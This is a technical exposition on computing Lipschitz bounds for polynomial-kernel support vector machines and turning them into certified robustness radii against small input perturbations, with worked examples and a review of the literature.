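# Lipschitz bounds for polynomial-kernel classifiers and the robustness radii they guarantee

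## Polynomial-kernel classifiers and what a robustness radius is

A polynomial-kernel classifier assigns an input to a class by comparing it with stored training examples. It measures the similarity of two inputs x and y, each a list of n numbers, by the polynomial kernel k(x, y) = (x·y + c)^d, where x·y is the dot product, the degree d is a whole number, and the offset c is zero or positive. A weighted sum of these similarities, plus a constant, gives a score. With two classes, the sign of the score determines the predicted class. The best-known classifier of this type is the support vector machine.

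A small change to an input can sometimes flip a classifier's prediction. A robustness radius is a distance within which no change to the input can flip the prediction. One way to find such a radius is to bound how fast the classifier's score can vary as the input changes. This is called a Lipschitz bound, and for a polynomial kernel, computing it requires only the trained coefficients and the stored examples.

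The question arose in computer security, where *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, dates the first work to 2004. Soon afterwards, Lowd and Meek showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving the message readable. Malware detectors face similar opponents. Interest widened when researchers found that image-recognition networks could misclassify a picture, with high confidence, after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers proposed defences, but new attacks broke them. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017), Hein and Andriushchenko therefore sought guarantees that no later attack could overturn. For a given input, they wanted a proof that every successful change must exceed a certain size.

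### How training produces the score

It is easiest to begin without a kernel. The training set consists of points x_i with labels y_i equal to +1 or −1, and the classifier is f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and the number b is the bias. Ideally y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training point, so that each point lies on its own side of the boundary with something to spare. Among the classifiers that achieve this, training selects the one with the shortest w, because the empty strip between the classes has width 2/‖w‖. Real data rarely leave an empty strip. Each point therefore receives an allowance ξ_i ≥ 0, and training minimises

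½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ_i, subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 − ξ_i.

The user chooses the constant C > 0, which sets the price of a violation.

Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, solve this problem with Lagrange multipliers, using α_i ≥ 0 for each constraint on the score and η_i ≥ 0 for each constraint ξ_i ≥ 0. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each unknown is zero. The derivative in w gives w = Σ α_i y_i x_i, so the weight vector is a combination of training points. The bias does not appear in the objective, so its derivative gives Σ α_i y_i = 0. The derivative in ξ_i gives α_i + η_i = C, and because η_i ≥ 0, α_i is at most C.

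Most of the training points then drop out. A multiplier can differ from zero only where its constraint holds with equality, and this leaves each point in one of three positions:

- If y_i f(x_i) > 1, the point clears its constraint with room to spare, and α_i = 0.
- If 0 < α_i < C, the point sits exactly on the edge of the strip, with y_i f(x_i) = 1.
- If the point needs an allowance, because it lies inside the strip or on the wrong side, then η_i = 0 and α_i = C.

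The points with α_i > 0 are the support vectors. The lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) report that, empirically, they usually make up around a tenth of the training set. The proportion depends on the data and on C, and noisy data with overlapping classes will produce many more support vectors.

The kernel enters by substitution. Once w = Σ α_i y_i x_i goes back into the problem, the training points appear only in dot products with one another, and replacing every dot product by k(x_i, x_j) produces a non-linear classifier at almost no extra cost. Training now maximises

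Σ α_i − ½ Σ_ij α_i α_j y_i y_j k(x_i, x_j), subject to 0 ≤ α_i ≤ C and Σ α_i y_i = 0.

Write β_i = α_i y_i for the signed coefficient of support vector x_i, and let N be the number of support vectors. The score is

f(x) = Σ β_i (x_i·x + c)^d + b,

with |β_i| ≤ C for every i and Σ β_i = 0. The bias cancels from any difference f(x + δ) − f(x), so it affects where the boundary lies but not how fast the score changes.

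In the Python library scikit-learn, a trained model stores the coefficients needed to compute a bound, β_i = α_i y_i, in the attribute `dual_coef_`. However, according to scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines* guide, the library's polynomial kernel is (γ x·y + r)^d, which has an additional factor γ. This equals γ^d (x·y + r/γ)^d, so the formulas here apply with c = r/γ and with every coefficient multiplied by γ^d. The cap on the coefficients then becomes Cγ^d.

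A case small enough for hand calculation shows the whole procedure. Take inputs that are single numbers, the kernel (xy)², and two training points: 1 with label −1, and 7 with label +1. The condition Σ β_i = 0 forces the two multipliers to be equal. The kernel values are k(1, 1) = 1, k(1, 7) = 49 and k(7, 7) = 2401, so the quantity to maximise is 2α − ½α²(2401 − 98 + 1) = 2α − 1152α². The maximum is at α = 1/1152, provided that C is at least that large. The bias follows from f(7) = 1, and the trained score is

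f(x) = (49x² − x²)/1152 − 25/24 = (x² − 25)/24.

It equals −1 at the first training point and +1 at the second, and the prediction changes at x = 5 and x = −5.

### The score is an ordinary polynomial

In that example the kernel sum collapsed into a quadratic. The same thing happens in any dimension. For two inputs in the plane, x = (u, v) and y = (s, t), and degree 2,

(x·y + c)² = u²s² + v²t² + 2uvst + 2c·us + 2c·vt + c².

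Every term on the right is a product of something that depends only on x and the same thing computed from y. The kernel is therefore an inner product ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩, with the feature map

φ(u, v) = (u², v², √2·uv, √(2c)·u, √(2c)·v, c).

The classifier is linear in these six features and quadratic in the original two coordinates, so its boundary in the plane is a conic: an ellipse, a parabola, a hyperbola or a degenerate case of these. Collecting terms for general n gives

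f(x) = Σ β_i (x_i·x)² + 2c (Σ β_i x_i)·x + c² Σ β_i + b.

The third term is zero because the coefficients sum to zero. Ng and Ma (2019) point out in *CS229 Lecture Notes* that the offset c controls the relative weight of the first two terms. A larger c gives more weight to the linear part, and c = 0 removes it.

For degree d, the features are all the monomials (products of coordinates) up to degree d, and there are (n + d choose d) of them. A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels has n = 784, which gives 308,505 features at degree 2 and about 81 million at degree 3. People use the kernel form because evaluating it takes one dot product and one power, however many features there are. The polynomial form matters just as much for studying robustness, because the score has derivatives of every order, all derivatives beyond the d-th vanish, and the coefficients and support vectors determine the rest.

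### Perturbations and radii

An adversarial perturbation of an input x is a vector δ, small by a chosen measure, such that the classifier assigns x and x + δ to different classes. Two measures are most common in the literature. The ℓ2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is the ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. The ℓ∞ norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute change in any one coordinate, so the points within ℓ∞ distance r of x form a box with sides of length 2r. An ℓ∞ limit lets an attacker alter every pixel of an image a little, while an ℓ2 limit allows larger changes to some pixels if the others change less. A third measure, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute changes, and limiting it favours attacks on a few coordinates.

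A reported radius is hard to interpret without knowing its norm, because the choice of norm can change the number a great deal. Every perturbation δ of an n-pixel image satisfies ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n ‖δ‖∞, and √n is 28 for 784 pixels. If every pixel changes by 0.1, the perturbation has ℓ∞ size 0.1 and ℓ2 size 2.8. A guarantee for all ℓ2 perturbations up to size r therefore gives an ℓ∞ guarantee only up to r/28.

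The slope of a score is measured in the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and ℓ1 is the dual of ℓ∞. If the input to a linear score w·x moves by δ, the score changes by w·δ, which is at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂ and also at most ‖w‖₁‖δ‖∞. In both cases some δ attains the bound.

The exact radius of x is the distance from x to the nearest point where the prediction changes. Hein and Andriushchenko write it as a minimisation of ‖δ‖ over all perturbations δ for which some other class scores at least as high at x + δ as the class predicted for x. They also allow constraints, such as keeping every pixel of the altered image between 0 and 1. Constraints can only reduce the set of allowed perturbations, so a guarantee proved without them remains valid with them. The minimisation is typically non-convex, and a search can return a δ that meets the conditions but isn't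 the smallest.

For this reason, most practical methods bound the exact radius from above or below. An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction. If it finds one of size r, the exact radius is at most r. If it finds none, it gives no bound, because a better search might succeed. A certificate proves that no perturbation up to some size changes the prediction. That size is called a certified radius, and it is a lower bound on the exact radius. When a successful attack and a certificate apply to the same input and norm, the exact radius lies between the certified radius and the size of the attack's perturbation.

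In *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, Ranzato and Zanella (2019) define a classifier as robust on an input if it assigns the same class throughout the permitted region. The definition doesn't require that class to be correct, so a classifier can be robust on an input it misclassifies.

Certificates start from the score margin m(x), which for two classes is |f(x)|. The margin is measured in units of score, not distance, so two points with the same margin can have different robustness radii. In the one-dimensional example above, both training points have margin 1 and the nearest change of prediction is at 5, so the exact radius is 4 at the point 1 and 2 at the point 7, where the curve is steeper. Converting a margin into a distance requires an output-change bound ω(r), which |f(x + δ) − f(x)| cannot exceed for any δ of size at most r. If ω(r) < m(x), r is a certified radius.

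With several classes, the definitions apply to differences of scores. Suppose each class j has its own score f_j and the classifier picks the class with the largest score, denoted c in this paragraph. The margin against another class j is then f_c(x) − f_j(x). This difference is also a kernel sum over the training points, and its coefficients are the differences of the two classes' coefficients, so any bound on the output change of a two-class classifier applies to it. Many support vector machines instead train one two-class machine for every pair of classes (45 machines for ten digits) and pick the class with the most votes. A radius within which no machine's output changes sign is a certified radius for the vote.

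### Why every bound must name a region

The simplest output-change bound is a constant times the distance moved. A number L is a Lipschitz constant for f on a region if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y in the region.

If f is differentiable and the region is convex, the smallest such L is the largest dual norm of the gradient of f on that region. Within a region where L is known, a move of length r changes the score by at most Lr.

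Some classifiers have a Lipschitz constant that holds over the whole input space. A polynomial of degree two or more does not. For f(x) = x²,

|x² − y²| / |x − y| = |x + y|,

and this ratio exceeds any proposed L once x and y are large enough. Higher degrees and dimensions behave in the same way. Choose a direction u along which the top-degree part Σ β_i (x_i·u)^d is not zero. Then |f(tu) − f(0)|/t grows like t^(d−1) as t increases. Only if all terms of degree two and above cancelled would a global constant exist, and the classifier would then be linear.

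Every Lipschitz bound for a polynomial kernel must therefore be stated for a particular region, which may be a ball around the input, a box, or the set of legal images, whose pixels lie between 0 and 1. Hein and Andriushchenko argue for local constants even where a global one exists. They describe an ideal robust classifier as nearly flat over large areas and steep only in the transitions between classes, so a global constant reflects the steep zones and badly overstates the slope elsewhere.

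The choice of region still affects which radii can be certified, as the one-dimensional example shows. The slope of (x² − 25)/24 is x/12. Between 6 and 8 it is at most 2/3, so a move of up to 1 from the point 7 changes the score by at most 2/3. This is less than the margin of 1, so 1 is a certified radius. For a radius of 1.5, the slope between 5.5 and 8.5 can reach 0.708, and 1.5 × 0.708 is about 1.06, which is more than the margin. The certificate fails, although the exact radius is 2 and no move of 1.5 changes the prediction. It fails because the slope is greatest at 8.5, where the score is moving away from zero, and the bound applies that slope to moves in the other direction as well. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, describe the same limitation in program analysers that over-approximate what a program can do. Whatever such a tool proves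 is true, but it can fail to prove other things that are true.

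## From a bound on the score to a guaranteed radius

In the one-dimensional example, at the point 7, a radius of 1 satisfied ω(r) < m(x) and a radius of 1.5 did not. Any r that satisfies this inequality is safe because the score cannot reach zero within that distance of x. The best certificate from a given bound is therefore the largest such r.

A larger ball contains every smaller one, so ω never decreases as r grows. When ω is continuous and increasing, the limit is the solution of ω(r) = m(x). At that distance the score may be zero, and the prediction then depends on how the classifier breaks ties, so the guarantee covers only perturbations strictly smaller than the solution.

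### The theorem of Hein and Andriushchenko

Theorem 2.1 of Hein and Andriushchenko uses the gradient to give such a bound for any classifier with continuously differentiable scores. For two classes, we can assume f(x) > 0, replacing f by −f if necessary. The theorem uses an ℓp norm, (Σ|δ_k|^p)^(1/p), for perturbations and the dual ℓq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, for gradients. The proof has four steps.

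1. Move in a straight line from x to x + δ. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the slopes along the way add up to the total change: f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + tδ)·δ dt.
2. Suppose the prediction at x + δ is different. Then f(x + δ) ≤ 0, so the score has fallen by at least f(x), and f(x) ≤ ∫₀¹ |∇f(x + tδ)·δ| dt.
3. Hölder's inequality, |u·v| ≤ ‖u‖_q ‖v‖_p, separates the size of the perturbation from the slope: f(x) ≤ ‖δ‖_p ∫₀¹ ‖∇f(x + tδ)‖_q dt.
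4. The path depends on the unknown δ, so fix a radius R and let S(R) be the largest value of ‖∇f(y)‖_q over all y within distance R of x. If ‖δ‖_p ≤ R, the whole path lies in that ball, the integral is at most S(R), and ‖δ‖_p ≥ f(x)/S(R).

Step 4 applies only to perturbations no longer than R. A perturbation that changes the prediction is therefore either longer than R or at least m(x)/S(R) long, and the certified radius is

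min{R, m(x)/S(R)}.

Any R gives a valid certificate, but some values certify a much larger radius than others. At the point 7, where the margin is 1, the steepest slope within distance R is S(R) = (7 + R)/12. With R = 1 the quotient is 1.5, but the slope bound holds only out to distance 1, so the certificate is 1. With R = 2 the slope bound is larger, and the quotient and the certificate are both 1.33. As R grows, the first term in the minimum rises and the quotient falls, so the best R is where they are equal. In this example R(7 + R) = 12, which gives R ≈ 1.42. In general the best R satisfies R·S(R) = m(x), so the theorem amounts to the original rule with ω(r) = r·S(r).

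Hein and Andriushchenko find this R by binary search, which works because the quotient decreases as R grows. They justify the search by stating that their slope bound decreases, but the bound is a maximum over a growing ball, so it cannot decrease.

They also compared the guarantees from the local ball with those from a global constant, using neural networks with one hidden layer, for which a global constant exists. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the global constant gave on average 69% of the local guarantee for networks trained without regularisation. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it gave 13% for networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The global constant gave weaker guarantees under every training method they tried.

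For a linear score w·x + b, the theorem gives the exact radius. The gradient is w everywhere, so S(R) = ‖w‖_q for every R. R can therefore be arbitrarily large, and the radius is |w·x + b|/‖w‖_q. Some perturbation of this size brings the score to zero. In the ℓ2 norm, it is δ = −f(x)w/‖w‖₂². In the ℓ∞ norm, it moves each coordinate by |f(x)|/‖w‖₁ in the direction that reduces the margin. For example, the score 3u + 4v − 5 equals 20 at the point (3, 4), so the exact radius is 20/5 = 4 in ℓ2 and 20/7, about 2.86, in ℓ∞. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), which studies how rounding errors undermine certificates, lists the linear ℓ2 radius among the exact ones.

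### A closed form, and bisection when there is none

Theorem 2.1 uses the steepest slope in the ball for the whole path, although the path reaches the edge of the ball only at its end. Using S(s) at each distance s from x instead gives ω(r) = ∫₀^r S(s) ds, which is never larger than r·S(r).

For the kernel (x·y)^d and ℓ2 perturbations, the slope at distance s is at most dB(‖x‖ + s)^(d−1), where the constant B depends only on the coefficients and the support vectors. Integrating from 0 to r gives

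ω(r) = B[(‖x‖ + r)^d − ‖x‖^d].

Setting this equal to m and solving for r takes one line: (‖x‖ + r)^d = ‖x‖^d + m/B, and so

r = (‖x‖^d + m/B)^(1/d) − ‖x‖.

When the margin is small, r is close to m/(dB‖x‖^(d−1)), the margin divided by the slope bound at x. When the margin is large, r grows only like the d-th root of m/B. At equal margins, an input farther from the origin gets a smaller radius because the slope bound there is larger.

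A bound of the same form can be derived in feature space. In *A Novel Robust Optimization Model for Nonlinear Support Vector Machine*, Maggioni and Spinelli (2023) derived closed-form limits on how far a perturbed input can move in feature space for several common kernels, in order to train classifiers on uncertain data. Multiplying such a limit by the feature-space norm ‖w‖ bounds the change in output. For the kernel (x·y)^d, B = ‖w‖ is a valid choice.

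In the one-dimensional example, the score is (x² − 25)/24, so d = 2 and B = 1/24. The results for the two training points, both with margin 1, are as follows.

| Input | r·S(r) = m | Closed form | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | √(1 + 24) − 1 = 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 1.42 | √(49 + 24) − 7 = 1.54 | 2 |

At the point 1, the nearest change of prediction lies away from the origin. The score increases in that direction exactly as fast as the bound allows, so the closed form is exact. At the point 7, the nearest change lies toward the origin, and the slope decreases along the way. No bound that depends only on ‖x‖ and r can account for this decrease.

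*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) proves that there is always a different score with the same boundary that avoids the loss. If the predicted class's score equals the distance from the boundary and the other classes score zero, the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant is the exact radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, describes classifiers trained to approach this condition, with a slope of exactly 1 around the boundary.

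If f is a polynomial of degree two or more, its slope ‖∇f‖₂ cannot be constant on any open region, because the highest-degree part of ‖∇f‖₂² is a sum of squares that are not all zero. Dividing the margin of a non-linear polynomial-kernel classifier by a single constant must therefore underestimate the radius at some points near any smooth stretch of boundary.

If c > 0, the bound usually mixes several powers of r and has no convenient inverse, but bisection can find the limiting radius for any increasing ω. It starts with one radius that passes the test ω(r) < m and one that fails, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half with one passing and one failing endpoint. For R(7 + R) = 12, starting from 1 and 2, the midpoint 1.5 fails, 1.25 passes, 1.375 passes and 1.4375 fails. Stopping there gives 1.375, which is a valid certificate because it passed. Twenty halvings of an interval of length 1 locate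 the limiting radius to within a millionth.

Brau and colleagues use the word *verifier* for a program that takes a fixed radius and either proves robustness or returns "unknown", and *certifiable* for a classifier from which a program can compute a radius directly. Bisection can also find a radius with a verifier, by calling it repeatedly and halving or raising the radius each time. If the verifier is incomplete, the result may be smaller than the exact radius, but the largest radius it has proved is still a valid certificate.

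### Several classes

With several scores, Theorem 2.1 applies to the difference f_a − f_j between the predicted class a and each rival j, and the certified radius is the smallest radius this gives over all rivals. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses the same structure for neural networks, with a Lipschitz constant L_j for each pair of classes and the test m_j > L_j ε on each rival's margin m_j. Every rival has to be checked because the runner-up may not give the smallest radius. If the runner-up trails by 1 and its difference has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the input must move at least 1 before the runner-up can catch up, while a rival that trails by 2 with a constant of 10 may catch up after a move of only 0.2.

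Bounding each score separately takes less computation. If every score has Lipschitz constant L, then f_a can fall by at most Lr and f_j can rise by at most Lr, so their difference changes by at most 2Lr. This is why many published radii contain a factor of 2.

The factor √2 comes from treating the scores as one vector F, with ‖F(x) − F(y)‖₂ ≤ L‖x − y‖₂. The difference f_a − f_j is the dot product of F with a vector that has a 1 in position a, a −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Its length is √2, so the difference has Lipschitz constant √2·L. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a systematic review, prove the general version with Hölder's inequality. If L bounds the change from ℓp inputs to ℓp outputs, the prediction is unchanged for

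‖δ‖_p < m(x) / (2^(1−1/p) L),

where m(x) is the gap between the two highest scores. The factor is 1 for ℓ1, √2 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞. Brau and colleagues give the same formula but include equality, where a tie is possible. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) also uses it, and counts the radius as zero when the prediction is wrong.

The smaller factor does not always give the larger radius, because L is a different constant in each method. The Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector is at least as large as the largest constant of any single score, and with K classes it can be √K times as large.

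Both shortcuts can greatly underestimate the radius when the scores share a common part. Take f_1 = 100u + v and f_2 = 100u − v at a point with v = 1. The difference is 2v, with margin 2 and slope 2, so the exact radius is 1. Each score alone has a slope of about 100, so the first shortcut gives a radius of 0.01. The vector of scores has Lipschitz constant 141.4, so the second also gives 0.01. The term 100u has no effect on the prediction but accounts for nearly all of both bounds. Bounding the difference as a single kernel sum avoids this with little extra computation.

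Ranzato and Zanella illustrate the same loss with ranges of scores. Suppose that over the permitted region one class scores between 3.5 and 4 and the next-highest class scores between 2 and 3.2, so the prediction never changes. Slightly loose bounds of 3.4 to 4.2 and 1.5 to 3.5 overlap, so comparing them cannot prove that the prediction stays the same.

### One-versus-one voting

When a separate machine decides between each pair of classes, the smallest certified radius over all the machines is always safe, but it is often smaller than necessary. If there are K classes and the predicted class wins all K − 1 of its pairwise votes, every other class has lost at least one vote and can have at most K − 2. Votes between the other classes then can't change the prediction, so the smallest radius among the K − 1 machines that involve the predicted class is enough. For ten digits, this means taking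 the minimum over 9 machines instead of 45.

If the winner has lost a contest, or if some of its machines have very small radii, counting votes can certify a larger radius than taking the minimum over machines. Ranzato and Zanella keep an interval of possible votes for each class. A machine whose output cannot change adds one to both limits of the class it votes for. An undecided machine adds one to the upper limit of both its classes and nothing to the lower limits. The winner is safe if its lower limit exceeds every rival's upper limit. (Their printed formula compares a class's lower limit with its own upper limit, evidently a misprint, since the proof uses the correct comparison.) To get a radius, one can sort the machines by certified radius and treat each as undecided once r reaches that radius. The certificate ends at the smallest r where the winner's lower limit no longer exceeds every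 rival's upper limit.

*A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale, 2021) counts weighted votes in much the same way. A voter counts for the correct class only if no permitted perturbation changes its vote, and for a rival if some permitted perturbation would make it choose that rival.

Counting votes still loses information in two ways. One is that a loose bound on a single machine can leave the result undecided. In a three-class example from Ranzato and Zanella, class 3 wins both its contests everywhere in the region, but the bound for classes 2 and 3 is too loose to prove it. The winner between classes 1 and 2 changes within the region. Classes 1, 2 and 3 therefore get vote intervals of 0 to 1, 0 to 2 and 1 to 2, and no class can be ruled out. A tighter bound on the machine for classes 2 and 3 would prove that class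 3 wins.

Tighter bounds do not help when two machines change their votes under different perturbations. Suppose there are five classes and the winner beats the other four, which have 2, 2, 1 and 1 votes. One perturbation makes the winner lose to the first of the one-vote classes, the opposite perturbation makes it lose to the second, and no perturbation does both. The winner always keeps at least 3 votes and no rival exceeds 2, so the prediction is stable. However, the intervals allow both losses at once, which reduces the winner's lower limit to 2 votes, so the certificate fails. Proving stability here requires examining the machines jointly.

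### Norms, pixel limits and units

A certified ℓ2 radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/√n. Converting that radius back to ℓ2 still gives r/√n, because an ℓ∞ radius guarantees only the same radius in ℓ2.

Computing the slope in the dual norm from the start is usually better than converting an ℓ₂ radius. For a linear score, the direct ℓ∞ radius is m/‖w‖₁ and the converted one is m/(√n‖w‖₂). They are equal if all the weights have the same absolute value. If only one weight is non-zero, the converted radius for a 784-pixel image is 1/28 of the true one.

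Limits on the input can enlarge the certificate. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, Hein and Andriushchenko take the largest slope over the part of the ball that lies inside this box. The proof still works because this intersection is convex, so it contains the straight path from x to x + δ. For a polynomial kernel, the box also allows a single constant L for all valid images, since the slope is continuous and the box is bounded. Then m(x)/L is a certificate that requires no search over R, though it is usually smaller than the one from the local method.

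For linear scores, the exact radius inside the box [0, 1]ⁿ can be computed in time proportional to n log n. In the ℓ2 case, each coordinate moves in proportion to its weight until it reaches 0 or 1, and the remaining coordinates move further to compensate. For example, take the score u + v − 0.5 at the point (0.1, 0.9). The shortest change that reaches the boundary subtracts 0.25 from both coordinates and has length 0.354, but it makes u negative. Inside the box, u can fall by only 0.1, so v must fall by 0.4, which increases the radius to 0.412.

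Many pipelines rescale the features before classification, so a radius in scaled units must be converted back to the original units. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) gives the general rule that if the preprocessing has Lipschitz constant L, a radius R in the preprocessed space guarantees a radius R/L in the original space. For example, dividing pixel values from 0 to 255 by 255 gives L = 1/255, so a radius of 0.01 becomes 2.55 grey levels.

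Standardisation divides each feature by its standard deviation σ_k, so L is 1 over the smallest σ_k. Suppose the standard deviations are 15 years for age and 0.5 units for a blood test. A scaled radius of 0.2 then becomes 0.1 in the original units, although the certificate covers a change of 3 years in age alone. One almost constant feature can therefore make the converted radius nearly useless. Dividing each gradient component by its σ_k and bounding the slope in the original units avoids part of this loss.

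Rescaling the output does not change the radius, because multiplying f by k > 0 multiplies both the margin and every slope by k. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) makes this point about temperature, a constant by which many classifiers divide their scores, and *LiST* (2026) treats dividing by a temperature τ as scaling the Lipschitz constant by 1/τ. A small Lipschitz constant or a small ‖w‖ is therefore evidence of robustness only when compared with the margin.

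Adding a constant to f changes the radius because it shifts the margin but not ω. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026), which represents ensembles of decision trees as kernel classifiers, therefore includes the intercept in the margin.

These rules assume exact arithmetic. Murray added enormous biases to one layer of a digit classifier and cancelled them in the next. This left the Lipschitz constants unchanged but greatly magnified the rounding errors. A formally verified certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, but for 24 of the approved images, a search found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. The same search found no such images for the original network. Murray therefore bounds the rounding error separately over the whole ball and requires a margin large enough to cover both that error and the Lipschitz bound.

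## Bounding the change one support vector at a time

The score of a polynomial-kernel classifier is a sum with one term for each support vector. The simplest bound on the change in the score limits the change in each term separately and adds up the limits. Its proof uses only the binomial theorem and Hölder's inequality, and the bound holds for perturbations measured in any norm.

### From one term to the whole score

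Write a_i = x_i·x + c for the number that the kernel raises to the power d. When the input moves by δ, this number moves by t_i = x_i·δ, and the binomial theorem gives

(a_i + t_i)^d − a_i^d = Σ_{k=1}^{d} (d choose k) a_i^(d−k) t_i^k.

Replacing a_i and t_i by their absolute values makes every term on the right non-negative and cannot reduce the size of the total. The result is again a difference of two powers, so

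|(a_i + t_i)^d − a_i^d| ≤ (|a_i| + |t_i|)^d − |a_i|^d.

When a_i = 2 and d = 3, moving by t_i = 1 changes the cube by 19, which equals the bound, while moving by −1 changes it by 7.

Hölder's inequality limits the move itself. If δ has size at most r, then |t_i| ≤ r‖x_i‖_*, where ‖·‖_* is the dual norm: ℓ2 for ℓ2 perturbations and ℓ1 for ℓ∞ perturbations. Weighting each term by |β_i| and adding gives

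ω(r) = Σ |β_i| [(|a_i| + r‖x_i‖_*)^d − |a_i|^d].

No term in this sum can be made smaller, because some δ of size r moves a_i away from zero by the full r‖x_i‖_* and so changes that term by exactly the stated amount. All the looseness comes from adding the terms, which assumes that one δ is the worst possible for every support vector at once and that no two changes offset each other.

In the one-dimensional example, the support vectors are 1 and 7, with coefficients −1/1152 and +1/1152. At the input 7, a_i is 7 for the first and 49 for the second, so

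ω(r) = [(7 + r)² − 7² + (49 + 7r)² − 49²]/1152 = 50(r² + 14r)/1152.

This bound reaches the margin of 1 at r = 1.49, while the exact radius is 2. The coefficient of x² in the true score is 48/1152, because the two contributions have opposite signs (49 − 1). The bound adds their magnitudes, which gives 50 instead of 48.

The bound takes little computation. Evaluating the score already requires every a_i, and the norms ‖x_i‖_* are the same for all inputs, so a program can compute them once and store them. Evaluating the bound at each r then takes one pass over the support vectors, so a twenty-step bisection takes twenty passes. For very small r, subtracting two nearly equal powers loses significant digits. The binomial sum with absolute values avoids this because all its terms are non-negative.

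A small change improves the bound without extra computation. If f(x) > 0, only a fall in the score can flip the prediction. Since a_i + t_i stays between a_i − r‖x_i‖_* and a_i + r‖x_i‖_*, one can take the minimum of β_i z^d over z in that interval, sum these minima over i, and check whether the sum plus b is positive. At the input 7, this raises the certified radius from 1.49 to 1.89. The interval method of Ranzato and Zanella works the same way on boxes, in time proportional to dN.

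### One constant for a whole ball

The gradient of the score at a point y is d Σ β_i (x_i·y + c)^(d−1) x_i. If y lies within r of x, then |x_i·y + c| is at most ‖x_i‖_*(‖x‖ + r) + c. The triangle inequality therefore gives a Lipschitz constant on the ball of radius r around x:

L = d Σ |β_i| ‖x_i‖_* (‖x_i‖_*(‖x‖ + r) + c)^(d−1).

The product rL is never smaller than ω(r), because it uses the steepest slope for the whole move and ignores the angle between x and each support vector. In the example, solving rL = 1 at the input 7 gives a radius of 1.38 instead of 1.49. But L depends on the input only through its norm, so one constant covers every input of similar size. When pixels lie between 0 and 1 and perturbations are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, no valid image has norm above 1, so replacing ‖x‖ + r with 1 gives a single constant for all images.

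A bound of intermediate tightness appears in the robust training method of Maggioni and Spinelli. They multiply the distance an input can move in feature space by Σ |β_i| √k(x_i, x_i). With c = 0 and ℓ2 perturbations, this is

Σ |β_i| ‖x_i‖^d · [(‖x‖ + r)^d − ‖x‖^d],

which has the closed-form radius derived earlier, with B = Σ |β_i| ‖x_i‖^d. Since each term of ω(r) is already the largest change that its support vector can produce, ω(r) never exceeds this expression. It also handles ℓ∞ perturbations better. Maggioni and Spinelli convert them to ℓ2 first, which multiplies r by √n, whereas ω(r) uses the ℓ1 norm of each support vector directly.

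The resulting training constraint is sufficient for robustness but stricter than necessary, because in general no single perturbation attains the worst case for every support vector. Their Theorem 1 nevertheless presents the training problem as equivalent to guarding against every permitted perturbation. The proof derives only an upper bound on the change but uses it as the worst case.

Engineers who use kernels for regression rely on a still coarser bound. A Gaussian process's prediction is also a weighted kernel sum Σ α_i k(x_i, x). *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) proves that its Lipschitz constant is at most L_k √N ‖α‖₂, where L_k is the kernel's Lipschitz constant on the region of interest. *Data-Driven Nonlinear Regulation* (2025) uses the same formula in control. Since Σ |α_i| ≤ √N ‖α‖₂, the bound L_k Σ |α_i| is at least as tight.

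A loose Lipschitz constant does less harm in that setting. The error bounds there rely on a grid covering the region and need the constant only between neighbouring grid points. A finer grid compensates for a large constant, and the error bound depends on the number of grid points only through a logarithm. In certification, by contrast, the classifier's margin at a given input is fixed, so doubling L roughly halves the certified radius.

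### What makes the constant large

Let ρ be the largest ‖x_i‖_* among the support vectors. Then

L ≤ d · Σ|β_i| · ρ · (ρ(‖x‖ + r) + c)^(d−1).

Training caps each |β_i| at C, so Σ|β_i| ≤ CN. The coefficients also sum to zero, so the two classes contribute equally to Σ|β_i|, and the sum is at most 2C times the number of support vectors in the class with fewer of them. With 100 support vectors in one class and 10 in the other, this lowers the limit from 110C to 20C.

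How close Σ|β_i| comes to CN depends on how many coefficients reach the cap. The FAQ for LIBSVM, a widely used support vector library, shows a training run with 132 support vectors, 107 of them at the cap, so the sum is at least 81% of CN. But N itself has no effect on ω(r). Splitting every support vector into two copies, each with half the coefficient, doubles CN and leaves both the score and ω(r) unchanged. When the trained coefficients are available, it is better to add up their absolute values than to use the cap.

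The length of the data vectors has a much stronger effect. If c = 0, d = 3 and the coefficients are fixed, storing pixels as 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies L by 255⁵, about a trillion. If no coefficient is at the cap, training shrinks all the coefficients to compensate, and the certified radius is the same after conversion to the original units. The bound CN on Σ|β_i| does not shrink, so it can be useless on unscaled data.

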